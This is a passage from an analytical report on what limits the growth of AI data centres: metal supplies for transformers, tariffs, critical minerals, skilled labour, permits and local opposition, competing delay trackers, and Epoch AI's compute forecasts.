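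The model produces a shortage because it gives grid equipment a nearly fixed share of the metal. The 4.6% share comes from American manufacturing surveys, where it ranged from 4.15% to 4.99% between 2012 and 2021. A share of 4.99% reduces the 2030 shortage to 21.4%, and a share of 4.15% raises it to 36.7%. But American electricity demand barely grew in that decade, so the range is a poor guide to how much metal transformer makers could buy in a boom.

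Yao and Dvorkin also tested a 6.75% increase in the copper available, which reduced the shortage only to 26.0% because steel then ran out. The 6.75% comes from an International Energy Agency scenario in which clean energy's share of copper demand grows by about that much every year. Five years of such growth would raise the share by 39%, but the test includes only one year's growth. Steel is also not scarce in the quantities involved, since the United States makes about 80 million tonnes a year and the model limits grid equipment to less than 1% of that.

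The size of the copper limit is also hard to check. The paper puts the copper going into grid equipment in 2030 at 9,200 tonnes, but the transformers in its delivery forecast for that year would contain about 41,700 tonnes at the paper's own rate.

The recent past is a better test of the method. The model has enough metal for every grid transformer through 2029, but Wood Mackenzie found a 30% shortage of power transformers in 2025, when buyers were waiting 128 weeks. Something other than metal must have caused that shortage, and the obvious candidates are a lack of factory space and skilled winders. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that these limits could make the real shortage worse than the modelled one. They present their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and note that the model leaves out prices, substitution and inventories.

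The 2027 date for the start of a shortage is also only a rough estimate, because real orders are unlikely to arrive in steps as large as those in the model. Modelled demand in the moderate scenario doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, barely changes for two years, then jumps to 754 GVA in 2030.

The results are least useful for forecasting AI, because the model allocates transformers to data centres last. In the moderate scenario, data centres get only about half the transformers they need in 2027. But Dvorkin expects that in practice manufacturers will serve the highest bidder first. He told Trapnell that utilities would pass on the premiums they pay for equipment through electricity bills.

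When prices can adjust, a metal shortage can lead to lower investment in power and higher electricity prices. *The impacts of material supply availability on a transitioning electric power sector* (Qiu, Iyer, Graham and colleagues, 2024) adds 12 materials to a model of the world economy and energy system. When supplies could grow only at their historical rates, investment in power through 2050 was 12% lower than with unlimited materials, and electricity prices in 2050 were 14 to 41% higher. In a scenario with very deep emission cuts, investment was 34% lower and prices were 50 to 101% higher.

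These effects on the whole economy are serious, but an AI developer could pay double for electricity and still make money. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, buyers and suppliers have decades to adjust, so it can't rule out a sharp shortage in 2028. Their results still suggest that expensive metals would mostly slow construction by customers with less to spend.

### Electrical steel and its one American mill

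The Johns Hopkins model counts all steel as one material, but transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3% silicon. Mills roll it and heat it for days at around 1,200°C so that its crystals line up in one direction. The steel then magnetises easily along its length, so the core wastes less energy as heat.

Butler Works in Pennsylvania is the only American mill that makes grain-oriented electrical steel. Its former owner, AK Steel, was ready to close the mill before Cleveland-Cliffs bought the company in 2020, according to a Cleveland-Cliffs interview with S&P Global (2021). *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026) reports that demand has since recovered and that utilities have begun to order some transformers five years ahead, and it lists electrical steel among the main bottlenecks.

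Most transformers sold in the United States nevertheless contain no steel from Butler. Foreign factories make most of the large power transformers and about half of the distribution transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) cites a lower 2023 estimate, that 25 to 30% of distribution transformers are imported. It also reports that American assemblers import between half and three-quarters of their cores, and that core makers in the United States get 95% of their steel from one domestic supplier. These figures imply that between about an eighth and a third of new distribution transformers contain American electrical steel.

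The mill also did not stop waits for distribution transformers from falling, from about two years in 2024 to 30 weeks by the second quarter of 2025, according to consultancy figures that the Congressional Research Service cites. Waits for large power transformers, which use the same type of steel, grew. If steel were the main problem, both waits should have stayed long, although the two products may use different grades.

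The United States could still make more grain-oriented steel. The Butler steel mill received millions of dollars in October 2026 to expand production (WPXI, *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material*, 2026). The Energy Department said in 2022 that U.S. Steel's Big River mill in Arkansas could upgrade to make grain-oriented steel. U.S. Steel took about two years to add a line there for another type of electrical steel, used mostly in motors. A grain-oriented line would probably take three years or more, including testing by customers, so a company that approved one in early 2027 would sell its first steel around 2030.

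Gordon wants the government to support a second producer and better grades of steel. But investors have a reason to wait. *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* (McCormick, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Energy Department was reconsidering its 2024 efficiency rule for distribution transformers. A stricter rule would favour amorphous metal, a rival core material, while a weaker one would favour Butler.

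### What tariffs do to transformers

The United States taxes imports of many of the materials in a transformer. It put a 25% tariff on steel from most countries in 2018 and raised it to 50% in June 2025. In August 2025 it extended the 50% rate to transformer cores and the cut steel sheets inside them, and put a 50% tariff on certain copper products. The Congressional Research Service listed the 50% rates as still in force on 23 April 2026.

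Electrical steel makes up about 25% of the cost of producing a transformer, according to a survey by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2021). If a factory imports all its electrical steel and pays the full 50% tariff, its production costs rise by about 12.5%. A factory that buys American steel may not save much, because Cleveland-Cliffs can raise its price almost to that of taxed imports.

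AI developers can easily afford this. The transformers for a 1 GW campus cost at most about $320 million by the generous estimate used earlier, so a 12.5% increase would add $40 million, or 0.13% of the campus budget. The increase affects utilities more because transformers are a much larger part of their spending.

Tariffs can't explain most of the rise in transformer prices since the pandemic. Prices rose roughly 40% after inflation between 2020 and 2024, before the 50% tariffs took effect. The 25% steel tariff dates from 2018, so it can't explain a surge that began in 2021, although it kept American steel prices higher than they would otherwise have been.

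The tariffs' effect on where companies make transformers is clearer. From 2018, American factories paid a 25% tariff on imported electrical steel but not on finished cores made from the same steel. Imports of cores rose from $29 million in 2016 to $205 million in 2019, when nearly all of them came from Mexico and Canada. The tariff had protected the steel mill at the expense of American core makers. The United States closed the gap in 2025 by taxing imported cores, but this raised costs for the many American factories that still depend on them.

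Utility Dive reports that Japanese and South Korean mills kept selling electrical steel to American buyers despite the 25% tariff, which suggests that the domestic mill could not supply everything those buyers wanted.

The main risk for finished transformers is that foreign factories will sell to buyers in other countries. Mexico supplies 34% of American transformer imports by value and sends about 95% of its transformer exports to the United States, according to the Climate Leadership Council, so its makers have few other customers. South Korean makers can more easily sell to Europe or the Middle East. As long as every factory has a full order book, American buyers will probably pay most of the tariff to keep their places in the queue.

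Gordon recommends lower tariffs on transformer metals and parts. He also proposes tax credits for American factories, which would support the factories without making imported materials more expensive. Lower tariffs could help within months, while a new factory would take years. However, lower tariffs would mainly reduce prices, because most of the delay in getting transformers comes from factories already running at capacity.

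### Gallium, germanium and yttrium

China dominates the supply of several metals that AI equipment needs in small amounts. It refines nearly all the world's new gallium, which is used in lasers for the optical links between servers and in some power electronics. Two others are germanium, which helps optical fibres carry light, and yttrium, which is used in the ceramic coatings on turbine blades.

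China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. It has extended the suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027 (王, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Exporters still need licences under rules from 2023. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

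Exporters in China probably still need a licence for yttrium. In November 2026, China extended a pause on some rare-earth controls by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). But the pause covers restrictions announced in October 2025, and yttrium came under a licensing rule six months before that.

Both extensions expire in January 2027. If the ban returned, money would help much less than it does with copper. When China restricted rare-earth magnets in 2025, shipments to the United States fell sharply and some American factories had to stop production, according to the Climate Leadership Council. The affected carmakers could easily have paid more for magnets, which cost little compared with a car.

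Buying from another country may not avoid China's export restrictions. The October 2025 rules, now paused, would have covered some products made outside China from rare earths processed in China. The Climate Leadership Council warns that China could treat transformer materials the same way, which would affect factories in Mexico and South Korea that supply American buyers.

A gallium stockpile would be cheap because the quantities are small. American manufacturers use about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, so at $1,000 a kilogram, a two-year stock would cost $40 million. It would not protect American companies that import chips and lasers already made with gallium, so the foreign factories that make them would need their own stocks.

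New suppliers can also enter these markets faster than a new copper mine can open, because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore and germanium often comes from zinc smelters. An existing plant can add recovery equipment in perhaps two or three years, but its owner needs a long-term contract because China could lift its controls and push the price back down.

### Helium from the Gulf

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during processing and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's supply while processing natural gas, and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. The 2026 conflict with Iran put that route at risk.

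The conflict doesn't appear to have stopped the growth of AI chip production. Shipments of Google's TPUs rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC's managers talked about shortages of cleanrooms and packaging. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of an AI processor, so chipmakers can outbid welders, laboratories and balloon makers. A long closure of the strait would still be serious for South Korean memory makers, which have bought much of their helium from Qatar.

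### Substitutes, recycling and stockpiles

| Material | Substitute | Recycling | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | aluminium in cables and smaller transformers | works well | affordable for a single developer |
| Electrical steel | amorphous metal in distribution transformers | remelting destroys the crystal alignment | possible, since dry coils keep for years |
| Gallium and germanium | few | mostly from factory scrap | cheap |
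| Yttrium | few for blade coatings | little | cheap |
| Helium | other gases for some tasks | fabs can capture and purify it | difficult, because liquid helium slowly boils away |

Aluminium is the most useful substitute for copper in a data centre. It conducts electricity about 61% as well, so a wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. It is also much less dense, so the thicker wire weighs half as much as the copper one. About 175 tonnes of aluminium could replace the 350 tonnes of copper in a 1 GW site's transformers. Aluminium coils take up more room, which is acceptable in a transformer beside a building but usually not in a large substation transformer.

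Recycling will add little electrical steel by 2030. Yao and Dvorkin explain that ordinary remelting doesn't preserve the magnetic properties of core steel, so recycled metal needs further processing and tests before it can go into another core. Workshops that rewind old transformers avoid this by reusing the whole core.

Stockpiling materials helps only when the factory is short of them. A developer could buy 350 tonnes of copper and deliver it to a transformer maker, but would still have to wait for a place in the production schedule. A stock of finished transformers would save more time. Gordon thinks a useful government reserve of large transformers would be very difficult to create, because each is built for a particular site. Distribution transformers are easier to store. One supply cooperative in Kentucky keeps about 10,000 transformers and related items for its members, and sent out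 several hundred within days of Hurricane Helene in 2024.

The Congressional Research Service also describes a reserve in which the government would set a yearly target for transformer purchases and buy the difference if private orders fell short, without needing a large stockpile. Manufacturers could then expand with less fear of a collapse in demand, and the government would pay nothing in years when private orders met the target.

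## Skilled labour, permits and whether projects are late

A developer who has secured transformers, generators and chips still needs electricians to connect them and a local government's permission to build. AI companies can afford high wages and good lawyers, but an electrician takes years to train, and a county board may refuse a project at any price. Analysts disagree about how often such problems make data centres late. In April 2026, headlines said that half of the American sites due that year would open late or not at all. Two months later, SemiAnalysis replied that its forecast for the year had barely changed.

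### The trades that are short

Electricians run the cables in a data centre, connect the switchgear and batteries, and wire the racks. Pipefitters install the cooling pipes, and liquid-cooled racks need more piping. Line workers build the substation and power line outside. Commissioning engineers start last, so earlier delays leave them less time. They test everything together, for example by cutting the grid supply to check that the batteries and generators take over.

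Construction executives say they are especially short of electricians and pipefitters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). Apprenticeships in both trades usually take four to five years in the United States, and line workers need about four. Someone who starts in January 2027 will qualify around 2031. Apprentices do useful work long before that, but they need supervision, so the number of qualified workers limits how many apprentices can work.

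The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 819,000 electrician jobs in 2024, with median pay of $62,350. It projected about 81,000 openings a year over the following decade, but most of those replace people who retire or change occupation, and the total number of jobs grows by fewer than 8,000 a year. The trade body Associated Builders and Contractors estimated in January 2026 that the whole construction industry needed about 349,000 extra workers that year. Its model starts from expected construction spending, so it can't show how many of those workers should be electricians.

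### What higher pay does

Labour costs much less than chips. Suppose a 1 GW campus needs 2,500 electricians for two years. Doubling their pay from the national median would add about $310 million, or 1% of the campus's $30 billion budget. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe hyperscalers that pay inflated wages and provide on-site housing at Abilene.

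In the short run, most workers who accept such offers leave another project. At the same assumed rate, the 21 GW that Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add in 2026 would need 105,000 electricians, about an eighth of the country's total. The country trains far fewer than that each year, and most new electricians replace people who leave the trade. Higher pay adds some labour quickly, because people work overtime, postpone retirement or return to the trade. If half of those 105,000 electricians went from 40 hours a week to 50, the extra hours would equal about 13,000 more workers, or somewhat fewer because tired people work more slowly.

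In Georgia, competition for workers who can deliver large data centre projects is affecting other developments, according to a survey of the state's construction firms reported in Hansen's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026). Atlanta had nearly 2,900 MW of data centres under construction in mid-2026, compared with 1,803 MW already in service, according to the property firm CBRE's market report, *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026).

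Data centres are still a small part of American construction, and Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) forecasts that they will make up 4.5% of it in 2030. Developers can therefore hire workers away from many other projects, although data centres account for a much larger share of the work for electricians than for bricklayers. But construction markets are mostly regional, and Oxford Economics finds that the concentration of sites in places such as Virginia and Texas is raising building costs there. A developer can fly in crews from other states, but at a remote site it also has to house them.

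AI companies depend on some of the projects that lose workers. Transformer factories, chip fabs and power plants all need electricians to build them, and utilities need line workers for new connections. Paying higher wages to open one campus three months early can delay the substation that the next campus needs.

### Prefabricated modules

Developers can reduce the work on site by ordering parts of the building as prefabricated modules. A factory mounts switchgear, batteries and control systems on a steel frame, wires them together and tests them. The crew on site then only has to connect the module's ends. Other modules hold pumps and cooling pipes.

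The factory can build the modules while another crew pours the foundations, and it can be located where more workers are available. Factory workers repeat the same task, so they need less training than an electrician who has to solve a new problem in every room. If modules took over half of the 5,000 electrician-years at the 1 GW campus, and the factory did that work with half the labour, the campus would need 2,500 electrician-years on site and 1,250 in the factory, a quarter less in total. Unlike a wage premium, this lets the same workforce build more.

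Knuhtsen and colleagues report that prefabrication is long established in China and that American hyperscalers are now adopting it, partly to avoid another labour shortage like the one at Abilene. SynMax, which tracks construction from satellite images, reviewed 138 data centres due to open in 2025 and concluded that building time depends more on the construction method than on the company. Meta had the fastest of these projects, but its 11 projects took longer than the industry average.

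Modules contain the same breakers and transformers as any other electrical room, so they can't ship until those parts arrive. With modules, the developer also has to settle the design early, which is risky when each generation of AI chips needs more power and cooling per rack.

### How "half delayed or cancelled" became a headline

In February 2026, the market research firm Sightline Climate (renamed Currence in mid-2026) was tracking 777 data centres above 50 MW announced since 2024, with a planned total of 190 GW. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open that year. Wang (2026) reported in *Data center outlook* that only about 5 GW of this was under construction and that the other 11 GW had made no visible progress. She thought 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity could be late, because about a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 had slipped and developers had quietly postponed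 another 10% of projects.

Those figures were worldwide. On 1 April Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States, where about 12 GW was due in 2026 and some 5 GW was under construction. Bloomberg linked the gap to a shortage of imported electrical parts. Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, is typical of the coverage that followed, with "canceled or delayed" in the headline. But Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline was tracking only nine cancelled projects, about 1% of its list.

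Sightline also forecast fewer delays than its count of construction sites implied. If 11 of the 16 GW had not been started by late February, and building takes 12 to 18 months, then 69% of the capacity should have missed the year. Sightline forecast that only 30 to 50% would be delayed, which means that 8 to 11 GW would open on time, including 3 to 6 GW on which it could see no work. Its analysts apparently assumed that they were missing much of the construction under way.

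Even that forecast of 8 to 11 GW implied growth of roughly 35 to 85% over 2025, when a record of nearly 6 GW opened. Olivia Wang, who wrote the outlook, told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025.

### SemiAnalysis's reply

Writing for SemiAnalysis on 18 June, Knuhtsen and colleagues responded to the headlines. They said their forecast of the capacity North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months, and their forecast for rented space by less than 5%. They also said the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites.

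They blamed the gap on forecasts that take press releases at face value. For example, the developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the land. Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus at San Marcos, Texas, with only 50 MW promised for 2026, but some public trackers counted the whole 1.2 GW. SemiAnalysis moves a project out of its high-risk group only once the developer has secured at least two of three things: land, a source of power and permits. It expects most of the projects still in that group to open in 2028 or later.

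Sightline measures delay against the developer's announced date, while SemiAnalysis measures it against its own forecast. If a developer announces a site for 2026, SemiAnalysis expects it in 2028, and it opens in 2028, Sightline records a two-year delay and SemiAnalysis records no change. A 1% change in SemiAnalysis's forecast is therefore weak evidence of how often developers miss their announced dates.

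It doesn't prove the forecast is right, either. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW in operation by the end of 2026 as a success, but in June they could compare it only with the company's own guidance. Errors at single sites can also cancel out in a national total. For example, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected the first power at Oracle's New Mexico campus in 2029, while other colleagues of theirs wrote in September that gas could arrive in spring 2027.

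SynMax supplied a third estimate. In April the Financial Times used the company's satellite data to report that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 were at risk of slipping by more than three months. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes the method as pure observation, without interviews or permit reviews. This keeps companies' optimism out of the estimate, but a photograph of an empty plot can't show whether the owner is waiting for a permit, a transformer or a crew.

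| | Sightline (now Currence) | SemiAnalysis | SynMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | announced projects above 50 MW | filings and its own list of sites | projects with a published opening date |
| Judges progress by | public information sorted by software and analysts | permits, satellite images, site visits | satellite images and drone flights |
| Can miss | unannounced sites and work that isn't public | errors that cancel out, and anything outsiders can't check | the cause of a delay, and work indoors |
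| Sells to | energy companies, utilities, banks, Microsoft | technology and industrial companies, investors | investors, suppliers, builders |

All three firms sell the full data behind their public claims. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, Zou and Taylor advertise Currence as a way to separate real demand from press releases, so Currence gains when customers distrust announcements. SemiAnalysis gains when customers distrust cheaper trackers. Its customers include investors who own shares in equipment makers and would welcome news that orders are safe. Neither firm would profit for long from being wrong, but both have reason to exaggerate the other side's mistakes or the confusion in the market.

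### What had opened by late 2026

The delivery figures rule out the most pessimistic reading. Steele (2026), writing for the property firm JLL in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, reports that developers completed more than 2 GW in Dallas-Fort Worth and 1.7 GW around Austin and San Antonio in the first half of 2026. That is nearly three-quarters of the 5 GW that Sightline had found under construction for the entire year. Steele also counts 66 GW under construction across North America. Much of that will open after 2026, but Sightline's American figures for 2026, 2027 and undated sites total only about 16 GW.

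Property firms' totals also need careful reading. JLL reports more capacity delivered in Dallas over six months than the 1,433 MW that CBRE lists as the market's entire stock, so the two firms must define the market very differently. JLL's record 25 GW of "absorption" in half a year evidently includes leases on unfinished buildings, since the world had only about 44 GW of AI data centres in late November.

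Epoch AI's figures offer a rough check on the world total. Its estimate of 44 GW is about 14 GW above its figure of about 30 GW for the end of 2025. That increase is more than the 8 to 11 GW that Sightline's forecast implied, and well short of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expected in the United States alone. But both of Epoch's figures are uncertain, and they leave out ordinary data centres, which the other firms count.

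One of the sites the Financial Times named, OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, progressed faster than SynMax expected. Satellite images from early April showed six cleared plots, with work under way on only one. SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. By September the site was about to open. Oracle's claim to be on time was therefore roughly right for the first phase, though the planned 1.4 GW will take longer.

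The evidence suggests a record year in which many individual projects were late. It is not enough to determine whether 30% or 50% of Sightline's 140 projects were delayed, because the firm has not published which ones opened. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the forecast in late July, still using the February figure of 5 GW under construction.

The risk of delay may be greater in 2027. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) finds several projects ahead of schedule for the next few quarters, but about 4.5 GW postponed to late 2027. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead, whereas many of those due in late 2027 had not cleared theirs by June 2026.

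### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, which rents out AI computers, hired the developer DataOne to build a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States. It planned to finish the first 50 MW building in four months with precast concrete and prefabricated equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from public statements and satellite images:

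- **March 2025:** the companies promise 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.
- **June:** they move the first delivery to August.
- **September:** a DataOne executive says the 50 MW building is almost ready, and blames late suppliers for stretching four months to six. Satellite images show chillers, the machines that cool the water, for only 25 MW.
- **October:** the first 25 MW is ready.
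- **Mid-December:** the second set of chillers is still not in place.
- **January or February 2026:** the full 50 MW is complete.

The building took 10 or 11 months instead of four. Late equipment caused two months of the overrun, and slow installation and testing caused the other four or five. Prefabrication helped the shell go up very quickly, but the shell was already the easiest part of the job. The public record doesn't show whether a shortage of pipefitters and electricians slowed the installation and testing or whether DataOne had planned too little time for them.

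The building was four or five months behind its September target, but it took ten or eleven months to build, which is still faster than the industry's usual 12 to 18 months.

### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that rents sites to CoreWeave, said in its results for the third quarter of 2024 that it planned to begin handing over capacity at those sites by mid-2025. With its next results, it announced a 70 MW expansion in Denton, Texas, and said the changes had caused permitting problems that it had since resolved with CoreWeave. It also had to redesign equipment for Nvidia's new GB200 systems. Its new target was to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025.

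In its second-quarter report for 2025, Core Scientific blamed weather and construction for further delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion also contributed. On 29 October, satellite images showed several buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis told its clients that the year-end target could not be met.

The Denton project was delayed by its enlargement, permits, a new chip design, weather and possibly a failed transformer. Only the transformer has much to do with the shortage of imported parts that Bloomberg describes. Enlarging an expansion halfway through makes a site late without reducing what the developer eventually builds.

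### Why Texas has requests for 410 GW

Cancellations are even less informative about projects that were never likely to happen. In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers in Texas, nearly five times the grid's record peak demand of about 85 GW. Data centres made up over 87% of that, roughly 357 GW, up from 143.5 GW the previous October. At 21 GW of new data centres a year, the whole country would take 17 years to build what developers have requested in Texas alone.

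Developers file so many requests because a place in the queue is cheap and they can't tell which site will get power first. Suppose a company wants a 1 GW campus and asks five utilities for 1 GW each. It adds 5 GW to the national queue, builds at the site that gets the first good offer and withdraws the other four requests. A tracker would show 80% of its requested capacity as cancelled, although the company built everything it wanted. Landowners with no customer or money also apply, hoping to sell a site with a connection.

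Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as phantom demand. The remaining 99 GW is more than the grid has ever supplied at once. Texas now requires applicants to prove they control the land, to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and to accept power cuts in emergencies. According to SemiAnalysis, these rules have begun to slow speculative filings. The land rule probably matters more than the fee, because a developer filing requests in five places must secure a site in each, which is expensive.

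Utilities can't ignore the queue, because some of the requests are real. American utilities reported 303 GW of high-confidence commitments to large customers in early 2026, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026). At 21 GW a year, building data centres for even these commitments would take more than 14 years, so many of them will probably lapse too.

Rival forecasters nearly agree on how much of the planned capacity will be built. Zou and Taylor expect about half of the capacity announced in the United States never to be built. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects 50 to 60% of planned capacity to come online. SemiAnalysis is more sceptical of the Texas requests than either. All of these views are compatible with 2026 breaking the record.

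### Local opposition and moratoriums

In a poll cited by Steele, 79% of Americans supported US leadership in AI but only 14% supported a data centre in their community. Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills for a moratorium, a temporary ban on new construction permits.

Few of these bans would have stopped much so far. Maine's governor vetoed the first statewide ban in April, and Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that developers had planned less than 5 MW there. At least four Indiana counties have adopted moratoriums, but none had any data centres. Opposition usually defeats a proposal before the developer has bought equipment. In Michigan, for example, developers withdrew a $1 billion project in December 2025 after months of protest, and the township then stopped accepting proposals for six months (Latitude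 Media, 2026). A local official linked the project to Meta, which can build somewhere else.

Money helps developers overcome local opposition, though less reliably than it helps them get equipment. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Large developers also hold land in several places and move when one county opposes a project. Moving takes time because the new site needs its own studies and grid connection. JLL finds that 77% of the capacity under construction is in newer markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana.

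The resistance has probably grown since SemiAnalysis dismissed it in June. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in November, after the midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Developers would never have built most of that capacity, so any loss would be well below 191 GW. But these are three of the states where developers are building most, and a ban there would matter far more than one in Maine.

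### How much each cause matters

No public record lists the cause of every late project. Companies choose which problems to disclose, and they have a reason to blame the weather rather than their own planning. The causes also overlap, since a transformer that arrives two months late can leave 200 electricians idle, and they may have moved to another site by the time it arrives.

| Cause | Evidence from particular places | When it does most harm | What money can do |
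|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | finished halls without power in Santa Clara; missing lines at Abilene | before construction, or after the building is ready | pay for on-site power or accept power cuts |
| Equipment | two months of the Nebius overrun | during fit-out | reserve factory slots early |
| Labour | executives' reports; perhaps part of the Nebius overrun | during fit-out and testing | raise wages, buy modules |
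| Permits | Denton; Oracle's New Mexico campus | before construction, or after a change of design | hire experts, choose cleaner equipment |
| Local opposition | the withdrawn project in Michigan | before the developer orders equipment | fund local projects, or move |

The grid is the strongest candidate for the main constraint on sites where construction has not begun. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the talk of delays is exaggerated, but even they report waits of 7 to 10 years for a grid connection in several cities. American data centre construction fell in late 2025 for the first time since 2020, which CBRE blamed on permits, zoning and power (GlobeSt, 2026). By mid-2026, construction in CBRE's eight main markets had risen by a quarter to a record 7,481 MW, though the firm says power limits are still delaying completion.

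Once construction is under way, equipment and fit-out seem to matter more. Even small components can have very long waits. Suppliers quote three to five years for certain bushings, which are insulated parts that a large transformer needs for its voltage regulator. Experienced developers order such parts before they design the building, and some buy from Chinese manufacturers. For behind-the-meter power, buyers now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. These habits help explain why Sightline and SemiAnalysis both find that newer developers are late most often.

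Labour shortages are the hardest cause of delay to assess, because nobody publishes a count of sites that stopped for lack of electricians, and a shortage usually shows up as slower work or higher bids. A shortage probably delays a project by months, compared with years for a missing grid connection. But higher wages can't relieve it across the whole industry before the next apprentices qualify, so labour could become a more important limit if transformers and chips become easier to get.

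Local opposition probably has little effect on the capacity that opens in 2026 and more on what opens at the end of the decade, because a project that a county rejects in 2026 might have opened in 2029. If its developer finds no other site, trackers will eventually remove the project from their lists, and it will never count as late.

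## What the limits imply for forecasts of AI compute

Many data centres open late, but the world's supply of AI compute (the combined computing power of its AI chips) has kept growing quickly. Forecasters disagree about how long this growth can last and how sharply shortages would slow it.

### How fast compute is growing

The 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales of AI computing power since 2024 is already a slowdown, as Josh You points out in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 sales grew roughly sixfold, because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

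The total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than sales, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The surge of 2023 accounts for much of the difference. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow towards that rate, even without any shortages.

At the largest single sites, computing capacity has also grown faster than power capacity. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The gap matches the improvement in chips, which do about 40% more work per watt each year.

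Developers' plans nearly keep up with that trend. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by early September 2024. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to be the largest site at the start of 2028, with the equivalent of 3.7 million. Doubling every seven months would give about 5.2 million by then, so the plans are three or four months behind the trend. The size of the largest site is a poor guide to the world total, though, because a developer can set a record by putting chips on one campus instead of three.

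### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether developers could keep making their largest training runs four times bigger each year until 2030. That pace leads to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest training run, in calculations |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
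| Power across several American sites, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps that must happen in sequence | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would likely become the limit first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI estimated the power such a run needs by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used 16,000 H100s and 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double their output per watt, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

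Epoch AI then estimated the supply of power. It expected all American data centres to grow to 90 GW by 2030 and ordinary ones to use 60 GW of that, which left 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have 8 GW.

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW by 2030 was much too low. About 72% of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI. If the country also has 72% of the world's 44 GW of AI data centre capacity, it has about 32 GW, so the industry probably reached the 2030 figure four years early. Epoch AI had called its method conservative, since it relied on growth rates that utilities and banks projected before the boom reached its present size. Chips have also improved faster than the 28% a year Epoch AI assumed.

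Training runs, by contrast, have grown about as fast as Epoch AI projected. In Our World in Data's database, the largest run with a compute estimate is the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be about 210 times larger, and developers would reach that size in the summer of 2030 if runs grew fourfold a year. However, about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

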